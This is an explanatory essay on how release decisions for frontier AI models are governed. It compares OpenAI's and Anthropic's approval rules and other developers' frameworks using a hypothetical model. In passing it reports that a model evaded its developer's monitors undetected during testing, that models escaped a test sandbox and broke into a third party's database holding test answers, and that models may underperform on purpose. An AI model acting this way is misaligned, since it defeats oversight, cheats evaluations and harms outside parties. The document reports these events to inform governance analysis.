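# Who decides whether a frontier AI model with dangerous capabilities is released

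## How a release decision is made and what powers people can hold over it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on frontier models. A model that can repair a company's software can often also find ways to break into it. Developers therefore test a new model before release to learn whether it could help someone cause mass harm or cause it by itself. When the tests show that it could, the company that built the model usually decides whether to release it, change it or hold it back, under its own rules and a growing body of law.

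A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm through deliberate misuse or, as the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) adds, through accident. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, compares the safety frameworks, or published safety rules, of twelve developers. The dangerous capabilities that come up most often in it are helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Most frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the highest threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it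 can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

A developer can lower the risk with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who gets access, and protecting the model's files from thieves. None of these works every time, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. A release decision is largely a judgment about whether the residual risk is small enough, so crossing a threshold does not rule out release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached that highest cyber threshold, and OpenAI released it in September 2026 with extra safeguards.

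### From test results to a final decision

Suppose a company has trained a model named Kestrel, and early results suggest it is very good at breaking into computers. The steps Kestrel goes through follow the pattern in OpenAI's framework, and other developers use other names for them.

The testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of Kestrel, so they work with a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. They begin with automated tests that require Kestrel to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its score passes the warning level the company had set beforehand. Specialists then spend two weeks using Kestrel to attack an up-to-date web browser and operating system. It finds a previously unknown flaw, combines it with another, and takes over the machine.

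The testers put these results into a capability report, along with anything that might make them misleading. The report goes to an advisory group of senior safety staff, who can conclude that Kestrel has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more tests. They conclude that Kestrel has crossed it.

The company must now show what would prevent that ability from leading to a real attack. The safeguards report lists the ways Kestrel could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence that they work, and estimates the residual risk. It has to cover both malicious users who direct the model and harmful actions the model takes without being asked. The evidence is usually not conclusive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests built on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, up from 59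 percent for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, and for those the company had to rely on other safeguards, such as automated filters and account monitoring.

With both reports in hand, the advisory group makes a recommendation. It might judge the safeguards sufficient, ask for further evidence, or propose different conditions for the release. Then comes the final decision, meaning the choice that takes effect unless someone with the power to stop or undo it steps in. For Kestrel, the person making it has roughly five options:

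- Release the model to everyone, with the safeguards described in the report.
- Release it only to vetted users, such as security firms and the people who maintain widely used software.
- Add safeguards and assess the residual risk again before deciding.
- Retrain the model so that it refuses more reliably, or so that it lacks some of the dangerous knowledge altogether.
- Withhold it, either for good or until circumstances change.

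A developer can combine these options. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then planned a broad release in which only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cyber abilities. The process can also repeat. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard practice in risk management, in which the developer reassesses the risk after each new safeguard and, if it is still unacceptable, adds more safeguards, halts the release, or recalls a model already on the market.

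### Seven powers over a release

Several people and bodies can have a say in what happens to Kestrel, and public debate often fails to distinguish their powers. For instance, a company may state that its board "oversees" releases, which could mean that the board can stop a release or only that it receives a report. The table lists seven distinct powers.

| Power | What its holder can do | Example |
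|---|---|---|
| To be informed | See the reports and learn of the decision | A board committee receives Kestrel's safeguards report. |
| To advise | Recommend a course that the decider is free to reject | The advisory group recommends vetted users only, and the chief executive releases Kestrel to everyone. |
| To decide | Make the choice that takes effect if nobody intervenes | The chief executive sets the launch for Monday. |
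| To co-sign | Give or refuse one of two necessary approvals | Kestrel cannot launch until both the chief executive and a safety officer have signed. |
| To veto | Stop a release before it happens, whatever others want | The head of safety says no on Sunday, and the launch is off. |
| To reverse | Undo a decision that someone else has made | The board overturns the chief executive's approval and sends Kestrel back for more safeguards. |
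| To order a withdrawal | Take a released model out of use | After attackers use Kestrel against a hospital, a regulator orders the company to shut off access. |

The biggest difference between the powers in this list is between advising and vetoing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that being able to warn, audit or recommend is not control, because control requires someone who can stop the action while stopping it still makes a difference. Their example of a veto is a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn before liftoff and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

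A co-signature and a veto both give the holder power to block a launch, but if the holder does nothing, the launch waits for the co-signature and proceeds despite the veto. This matters when a company is in a hurry, because someone with a veto has to notice the problem and speak up in time, while someone with a co-signature can decline to sign until the evidence arrives.

The power to reverse also depends on timing. A board that hears about Kestrel's approval a week before launch can use this power much like a veto, but if it hears a month after launch, people may already have used the model to do damage. The table also leaves out whoever can appoint or dismiss the chief executive, which gives them some influence over every release even without a formal role in any of them.

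### Why the decision is hard

Test results can leave much doubt about whether a model has reached a danger threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold. It did not state that it believed Astra had reached the threshold until September 1. In the weeks between, it had to choose precautions without knowing whether the model had done so.

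Tests can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound, because users keep finding better tools and techniques after release. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it was able to do this undetected, although the company also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. Tests can also make a model look stronger than it is. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of attack-writing, but OpenAI worried that the test material might have leaked into the model's training data. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In the process, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

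Better tests would reduce these doubts but not remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems may show up only in real use. Testing a model's ability to complete a task also reveals little about its tendency to attempt it, a distinction made in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). One response to this uncertainty is to leave a safety margin by treating the model as somewhat more dangerous than the tests suggest. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often omit this margin.

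Even if everyone agreed on the size of the risk, they might disagree about whether to accept it, because the benefits and the harms fall on different people. The company earns revenue from Kestrel and its customers get a useful tool, while a hospital that loses its records to an attacker may have had no dealings with either. This is a reason to doubt that a company left to itself will weigh the harms properly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, a US government agency, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

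Holding a model back can also harm outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their vulnerabilities. A hospital might be attacked because Kestrel was released, or because nobody used Kestrel to find the flaw first. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, withholding Kestrel protects fewer people. Developers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what rival models already pose. Measuring it is reasonable, but it also gives each company a way to justify a release by pointing to the others.

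Finally, some releases are permanent. Most leading developers keep a model on computers they control and let users reach it over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. But a developer can also publish the model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that anyone can use to run a copy. People who download the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and no board or regulator can recall every copy. The powers to reverse and to withdraw such a release therefore do very little after the first day, and only powers that someone can use beforehand offer real protection.

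### Use inside the company

While its leaders debate Kestrel's release, the company's engineers may already be using it. Developers typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Models can do harm during this period even though the public has no access, as events in July 2026 showed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, without their usual safeguards. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance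 until an audit in July, Rosenbacke and colleagues write.

A model can also do harm from inside a company in less visible ways. An employee could misuse a version that never refuses requests, or a thief could steal it. A model that helps write its successors' code could sabotage that work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable, and the company paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

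Outsiders see little of how companies use their models internally. When a public model misbehaves, users notice and complain, and the company often responds. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal use produces no such signals, and Ziosi and colleagues find that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. Some companies have begun to treat internal use as a separate decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Without such a review, a person who can veto public release has no power over the weeks or months when the company is already using the model on its own systems.

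### The candidates

Five candidates have serious support to make the final release decision or hold a veto over it. Most commonly, the chief executive decides. A responsible scaling officer, a senior employee in charge of carrying out the safety framework, could also have to sign off, as at Anthropic. The safety staff who ran the tests could hold a veto, as could the company's board or an independent trust with power over the board. Or the company could need approval from a public regulator.

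Much of the argument for keeping the decision inside the company rests on knowledge. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that developers often know more than anyone else about their models and the tests behind them, but warns that leaving them in charge concentrates power in a few firms. How much that concentration matters depends partly on how developers behave. Supporters of the five candidates disagree about whether developers override their own safety staff and whether they hold dangerous models back when nobody forces them to. If chief executives nearly always follow the staff's advice, a veto for the staff would change few decisions, but if they often reject it, the case for a veto or a second signature is much stronger. A good record of holding models back would weaken the case for a regulator with the power to refuse a release, though the same companies might show less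 restraint when a rival was about to overtake them.

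## The case for the chief executive as final decider

At OpenAI, the chief executive has the last word on whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published rules of twelve developers and found that at most of them the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether a model goes ahead. OpenAI's rules don't argue at any length for giving the chief executive this power, but supporters of the arrangement have a good case.

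### Why one executive should decide

One reason to have a single decider is that the board can hold that person accountable. Suppose five people must all approve Kestrel, the imaginary model that is very good at breaking into computers. If attackers later use it to shut down a hospital, each of the five can point out that the other four agreed. When one person decides, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. Knowing this gives the decider a strong reason to read the safety reports carefully.

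A chief executive also has information that safety staff may lack. The testers know what Kestrel can do and how well its safeguards work, but they may not know that a government agency wants early access to protect its own networks, or that the company has too few engineers to watch for misuse around the clock. The chief executive can also address the shortage of engineers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the same person makes the release decision and provides the resources that the safeguards need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now requires a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, and that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent extra computing. An adviser could recommend spending that much, but only someone who controls the budget could order it.

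A chief executive can also act quickly. If a tester finds a jailbreak the night before Kestrel's launch, the chief executive can call off the launch in minutes without gathering a committee. The chief executive also oversees research, and so can step in long before a release. A safety committee with authority only over releases could not order a pause like the one in August 2026, when OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

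The most important argument for letting the chief executive decide is that somebody has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and the chief executive already deals with customers, governments and the public. OpenAI's safety advisers estimate the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their listed duties do not include estimating how many software flaws Kestrel would help hospitals repair, or how waiting another three months for it would affect them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, describe their own task in similar terms in a post covered by People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, writing that commercial competition, national interests and the interests of humanity all shape the company's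 approach.

OpenAI's written rules limit how much the benefits can count. Once a model crosses a "High" capability threshold, the company must not release it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, so a large benefit cannot excuse an unacceptable risk. But the rules don't give a figure for how likely a severe harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable. This is a weakness across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a figure, the decider has to judge what "sufficiently" means, and someone who is thinking about the benefits may settle for weaker safeguards than someone who is not.

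### OpenAI's rules, step by step

OpenAI's decision rules are in Appendix B of the framework's second version, which dates from April 2025. They give the main advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the decisions, and the appendix defines this as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. If Kestrel were OpenAI's model, it would go through these steps:

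1. Leadership appoints the SAG. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who settles any question on which the group needs a final answer.
2. The SAG confirms that the framework applies to Kestrel. This is obvious for a new frontier model, but an update to an old one can be a borderline case, and there the SAG's word is final.
3. The SAG reviews the reports on Kestrel's capabilities and safeguards, and it can ask outside experts for their opinion.
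4. The SAG advises leadership on whether Kestrel is, in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "safe enough to deploy."
5. The chief executive, or the person designated, decides, and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Suppose that in step 4 the SAG asks for three more weeks of testing, and the launch is on Monday. The chief executive does not have to wait. Under Appendix B, leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster," or block a decision by prolonging the debate. This rule is sensible, since an advisory group that could hold up a launch indefinitely by never finishing its advice would have a veto in practice. But the wording goes further than it needs to, because it lets the chief executive release a model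 on which the SAG has given no advice. OpenAI could have given the SAG a deadline instead.

Urgency is a weak justification for going that far, since the appendix has a separate emergency procedure that still involves the company's advisers. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report while the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

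The chief executive can also designate someone else to decide, and Appendix B has no rule about who that may be. If the chief executive handed the decision on Kestrel to the head of safety, the safety staff would in effect have the final say on that release. If it went to the head of product, the person deciding might have sales targets to meet. Either choice would weaken the argument from accountability, because the chief executive could later say that someone else had made the decision.

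The chief executive also has the final say on changes to the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which follows the same process as one about a release. A chief executive who found a safeguard inconvenient could therefore approve a change to the requirement, subject to the board's power to intervene.

OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's conclusions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. An employee could find out this way that the chief executive had rejected the SAG's advice on Kestrel. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases, but the framework does not require it to publish the SAG's recommendation.

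### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin explains that the company had concluded that the document, written mostly in December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. It made the decision because GPT-6 Astra appeared to be approaching the highest threshold for cyberattacks and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model when it escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. His admission is a problem for the argument that a chief executive has the fullest information, since reports from every part of a company are of little help if all of its experts have missed the same danger.

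OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 version by early December 2026, and Appendix B seems to be unchanged. The company has certainly continued to rely on the existing text. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, refers to Appendix B for the details of how it governs releases. On September 1, OpenAI used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra. The reasons Constantin gives for the rewrite concern the abilities of new models, so a new version might well leave the chief executive's role as it is.

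In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical," the highest level, but Astra reached it before the new version was ready. For a model at that level, the existing version only required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI set out the safeguards it would require in a separate post about Astra. When a company settles less in advance, more depends on the final decider's judgment and willingness to wait.

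OpenAI has meanwhile been adding decisions earlier in a model's life, with safety reviews now separating research, internal use and public release. According to its November 2026 account, the company may take the results of a review to the SAG, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. The word "may" leaves some doubt about how often the SAG is involved. Under Appendix B, however, the group must review every release the framework covers, including some powerful systems that only OpenAI's own staff will use.

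Training may get similar checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing any run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI is also working on a framework for this. If each new model requires several such decisions, a chief executive will probably have to delegate most of them, and who can be a designee will matter more.

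### Who decides at other companies

If the main advantage of a single decider is accountability, outsiders need to know who that person is. OpenAI's rules make this fairly clear, unlike those of many other companies.

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 percent for something the company had not mentioned to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The team assessed only what companies had promised in their frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. Companies do not always do what they promise. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the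 accompanying safety documentation, even though it had committed to sharing its test results. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that received the second-highest score for governance.

"Go/no-go" rules for deciding whether a model may proceed were one of the stronger areas. Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50 percent. OpenAI and five others scored 75 percent, while xAI and Cohere scored 10 percent. Developers scored much lower for having an executive dedicated to risk, and eight of them, including OpenAI, scored zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25 percent for having someone in a roughly similar role.

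Although go/no-go rules scored well, Stelling and colleagues concluded that it is often unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. A company can list the tests a model must pass and the executives who will discuss the results without settling whose view prevails if they disagree. The table shows their findings for six companies, based on the versions they assessed, which the companies may since have revised.

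| Company | Who decides or takes part | Score for go/no-go rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No specific role; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | At least 50% |
| Meta | A leadership team | 75% |
| Microsoft | Senior executives whom the company designates; there is also a "Chief Responsible AI Officer," whose duties are unclear | 75% |
| Amazon | "Amazon senior leadership" learns when a model crosses a threshold; the report goes to the senior vice president for the model's development team, the "Chief Security Officer" and legal counsel | 75% |
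| xAI | No clear decider | 10% |
| G42 | A "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel | 75% |

G42's arrangement differs most from OpenAI's. G42 was the only one of the twelve developers with a formal committee of managers dedicated to risk, and none of the committee's four members has a title that suggests responsibility for sales. But the researchers say only that the committee plausibly advises and challenges management, which leaves open whether management could overrule it.

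Two companies outside the table show that someone other than the chief executive can make the final decision. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee decides. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. However, neither company is a leading frontier developer, and Stelling and colleagues caution that companies may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments when they face less pressure to carry them out.

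The study found that many companies leave their executives a great deal of freedom without making clear which of them would answer for a mistake, though it does not show that executive control leads to bad decisions. This lack of clarity should trouble supporters of a single accountable decider as much as it troubles their opponents. Supporters can cite OpenAI's score of 90 percent for its advisory committee. But OpenAI scored only 50 percent for having people who can challenge management, though no other developer did better. The researchers also noted that its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

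### The conflict of interest

The main objection to giving the chief executive the final decision is that the same person answers for the company's revenue. If OpenAI delayed Kestrel by three months, the company would see the lost sales but could not count the attacks that the delay had prevented. Stelling and colleagues note that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and they found little such oversight in the AI companies' frameworks.

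In the post that People Matters describes, Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. They also call for common standards, so that developers who put safety first do not fall behind. The pause is evidence that a chief executive can choose caution even when it hurts the company's competitive position. But if competition makes caution harder for every company, as their proposal implies, the public has reason to want the decision to involve someone who does not have to worry about competitors.

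California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and it concerns the company as a whole more than any particular release.

The chief executive's power over the advisers makes the conflict worse. A member of the SAG who argues against releasing Kestrel in March may need the chief executive's approval to stay in the group the following year. This can affect the advice even if nobody makes a threat. Executives can also reorganize the teams that study the risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still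 exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, a chief executive who controls the advisers' positions and budgets could get advice that is less independent than it looks.

Supporters of executive control can reply that a veto might make the advisers too cautious. Suppose the SAG could block Kestrel. If it let the model through and attackers used it, courts and customers would demand answers from the company and its chief executive. If it blocked the model, the chief executive would have to explain the lost revenue, and hospitals would go without a tool that might have found the flaws in their software. The SAG's members would answer for neither outcome, so they might refuse whenever they had doubts, and there are always doubts about a new model. A chief executive has to answer for both kinds of mistake, and so has more reason to weigh the risks of release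 against the benefits.

The reply is a fair warning about badly designed vetoes, but a company could deal with much of the problem by making the adviser accountable too. The board could require written reasons for every refusal and replace an adviser who kept blocking models on weak evidence. The chief executive also doesn't bear the full consequences of both mistakes, because the company's losses from a catastrophe would stop at bankruptcy, while the harm to everyone else could be far greater.

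The reply is weakest for the kind of harm that the *Preparedness Framework* covers. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability under the framework only if the harm would be immediate or there would be no feasible way to remedy it. Because the company can end an unnecessary delay at any time but cannot undo thousands of deaths, it makes sense to give some power to a person who is inclined to refuse. The exception is when waiting is itself dangerous, for example because attackers already have a similar model and defenders need Kestrel to keep up.

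A smaller reform would have the SAG send its advice directly to the board again, while leaving the final decision with the chief executive. When OpenAI introduced the framework in December 2023, it planned for the SAG to send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, ETV Bharat reported. Appendix B no longer includes that requirement. The board's safety committee can ask leadership for reports, but it has to know there is something to ask about. Under the reform, the chief executive could still reject the SAG's advice, but would know that the board had read the same warning.

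## The case for a second signature by a responsible scaling officer

Requiring a second person to sign off on each release is a stronger check than sending the advisers' warnings to the board. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives this role to its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

The closest parallel in other industries is a bank's chief risk officer. The people who run a bank's lending and trading have a reason to play down the risks, because those businesses make the bank money. The chief risk officer judges the risks but doesn't run the businesses that profit from them. A second signatory could judge the risks of a model like Kestrel with similar independence. The chief executive has to think about customers, investors and hiring, while the officer can spend weeks on the evidence and refuse to sign until the testers have filled the gaps in it.

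The parallel with banks isn't exact. Banks see some loans fail every year and can check their estimates against the losses, but an AI company's officer has to judge the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Banks also answer to regulators who can inspect how they manage risk, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the RSO's role, is voluntary.

### What a second reviewer adds

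Adding a second reviewer stops more unsafe models but also blocks more safe ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each reviewer objects to 70 percent of unsafe models and, by mistake, to 10 percent of safe ones, and that any objection blocks the release. One reviewer then lets through 30 percent of unsafe models. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both miss an unsafe model 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time. Both approve a safe model 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so the pair blocks 19 percent of safe models. The table applies the same reasoning to 100 models, of which 20 are unsafe.

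| Reviewers | Share of unsafe models released | Share of safe models blocked | Unsafe models released, out of 20 | Safe models blocked, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 10% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Two | 9% | 19% | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| Three | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 21.7 |

The second reviewer stops about four more unsafe models and blocks about seven more safe ones, which is fewer than two safe models blocked for each unsafe one stopped. For the third reviewer, the ratio rises to about five to one. On these numbers, a second signature is worth having if releasing an unsafe model is at least twice as bad as blocking a safe one. That condition is easy to meet when "unsafe" means a real chance of thousands of deaths. Each further signature is harder to justify, and a company that kept adding them would eventually release almost nothing.

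### When the reviewers share information or a boss

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, but two executives at the same company rarely do, partly because they usually read the same report. Suppose the testers miss the danger in one out of five unsafe models, so nobody who relies on their report could notice it. Each reviewer still catches 70 percent of unsafe models overall, by catching seven in eight of the rest. Together the two now miss about 21 percent of unsafe models instead of 9 percent, and even a hundred reviewers would miss 20 percent. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a second signature from another of its executives would probably not have helped.

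A second signature also adds less protection when the officer works for the first reviewer, even if the two have separate information. Suppose the officer notices danger as often as before but objects only half as often once the boss has approved a model. The pair then releases 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5 percent of unsafe models. Compared with a single reviewer, this is half the improvement an independent officer would bring.

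Shared incentives do similar damage, though it is harder to measure. Two people who will both profit if Kestrel sells well may read ambiguous test results in the same hopeful way. They might even agree that the model is dangerous and both accept the risk.

### Anthropic's approval procedure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to be the latest. The procedure centers on a Risk Report, which covers every model the company has released, along with some of its more dangerous internal models. It has four steps:

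1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees criticize the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO for approval. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.
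4. They promptly share their decisions, the report and the employees' criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust that elects a majority of the board.

The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise they learn of the decision afterward. Even so, Anthropic's board receives the staff's objections without asking for them, which OpenAI's rules do not guarantee. At least 200 employees also see the full report, so the two signatories could not conceal a serious objection.

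The signatories are judging an argument more than a set of test scores. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its case on misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, on eight numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also includes Claude's review of this risk assessment. An AI reviewer may catch errors that tired people miss, but it could share the faults of the models under review.

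Anthropic's rules give the signatories less independent information. Anthropic must get a formal review from outside experts only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Even then, the experts may not receive the report until a week after the board does, when the chief executive and the RSO have normally already signed. Anthropic hopes to hold this review earlier.

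The four steps can also miss a release, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model. Suppose Anthropic finished Kestrel two months after the latest report. If Kestrel were significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic had already analyzed in public, the company would have to publish an analysis of Kestrel's risks. But the policy requires the four steps only for Risk Reports, not for these separate analyses. Kestrel's release would instead depend on the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and the policy does not define "relevant."

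Another problem with using the policy for a model like Kestrel is that none of the four capability thresholds covers cyberattacks, which are Kestrel's main danger. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern sabotage by misaligned AI and the automation of research. Anthropic has other policies for risks outside this one, but an RSO who wanted to stop Kestrel because of its hacking skills would have no threshold to cite.

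### The officer's duties and complaints from staff

Approving releases is one of six duties that Anthropic lists for the RSO:

- proposing updates to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or release models
- checking that major contracts, such as deals with companies that will offer Anthropic's models, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it provides enough resources
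- receiving and dealing with reports that someone has broken the policy
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy in unclear cases

The duty to check contracts may matter more than it seems. If the sales team promised Kestrel to a large customer by June, everyone involved in the safety review would feel pressure to finish by June. An RSO who sees the contract first can object before that pressure builds.

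Employees who suspect a breach can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect people who make reports from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on reports, including those it could not substantiate, and must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

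This channel is useful against an RSO who ignores the rules, but less useful to an employee who thinks the RSO followed every rule and still made a terrible decision, because a bad judgment is not necessarily a breach. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures and do not assess the results. For example, they could confirm that the RSO signed a report without assessing whether signing it was the right decision.

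### If the two signatories disagree

Suppose Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to release Kestrel and the RSO refuses to sign. The policy has no rule for this. The most natural reading is that Kestrel cannot launch, since the report goes to both of them for approval and approving releases is one of the RSO's duties. The RSO could also use the power to interpret the policy to decide that it requires both signatures.

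But the policy also has no rule on who appoints, supervises or dismisses the RSO. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, Amodei could install someone more agreeable to get the second signature. That would be risky for him, because many employees would notice and the board might step in, but the policy would not forbid it. The policy also requires the signatories to inform the board after they approve a report, but not when one of them refuses to sign. An RSO who refused would therefore have to decide whether to take the dispute to the board, and Anthropic would not have to tell the public about it.

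### Why it matters that the officer is a founder

The people who have held the post so far have had more protection than the policy provides. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer at the time, was RSO until October 2024. The company announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over. Kaplan may still be the RSO, but version 3.4 of the policy does not name the holder. Mint's *IPO* (2026) described him in October 2026 only as co-founder and chief science officer. In a post the following month, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads much of the company's safety work, but he did not call himself the RSO.

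Both men have large stakes in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, reports that on September 30, 2026, Kaplan held about 242 million shares, McCandlish 243 million and Amodei 245 million. If Kestrel's release raised the share price, Kaplan would gain almost as much as the chief executive. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens the financial motive, but founders have other reasons to want their company to succeed.

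The same stake makes a founder harder to intimidate. Anthropic's seven founders are setting up a jointly owned company that will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder will have one vote on how to use them, so Kaplan's vote will count as much as Amodei's. An ordinary employee who refused to sign might be risking a career, whereas Kaplan could lose the RSO post and remain one of the seven people who together control most of the shareholder vote. A founder may therefore be much more willing than a subordinate to object after the chief executive has approved, but is no more likely to be free of the company's incentives.

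Kaplan's other job raises a separate concern, because a chief science officer presumably helps build the models that the RSO has to judge. A bank would have a similar problem if it made its head of trading the chief risk officer. An outsider with no shares and no role in research would avoid both conflicts, but would need formal protection from dismissal, which the founders can manage without.

### What version 3 took away from the officer

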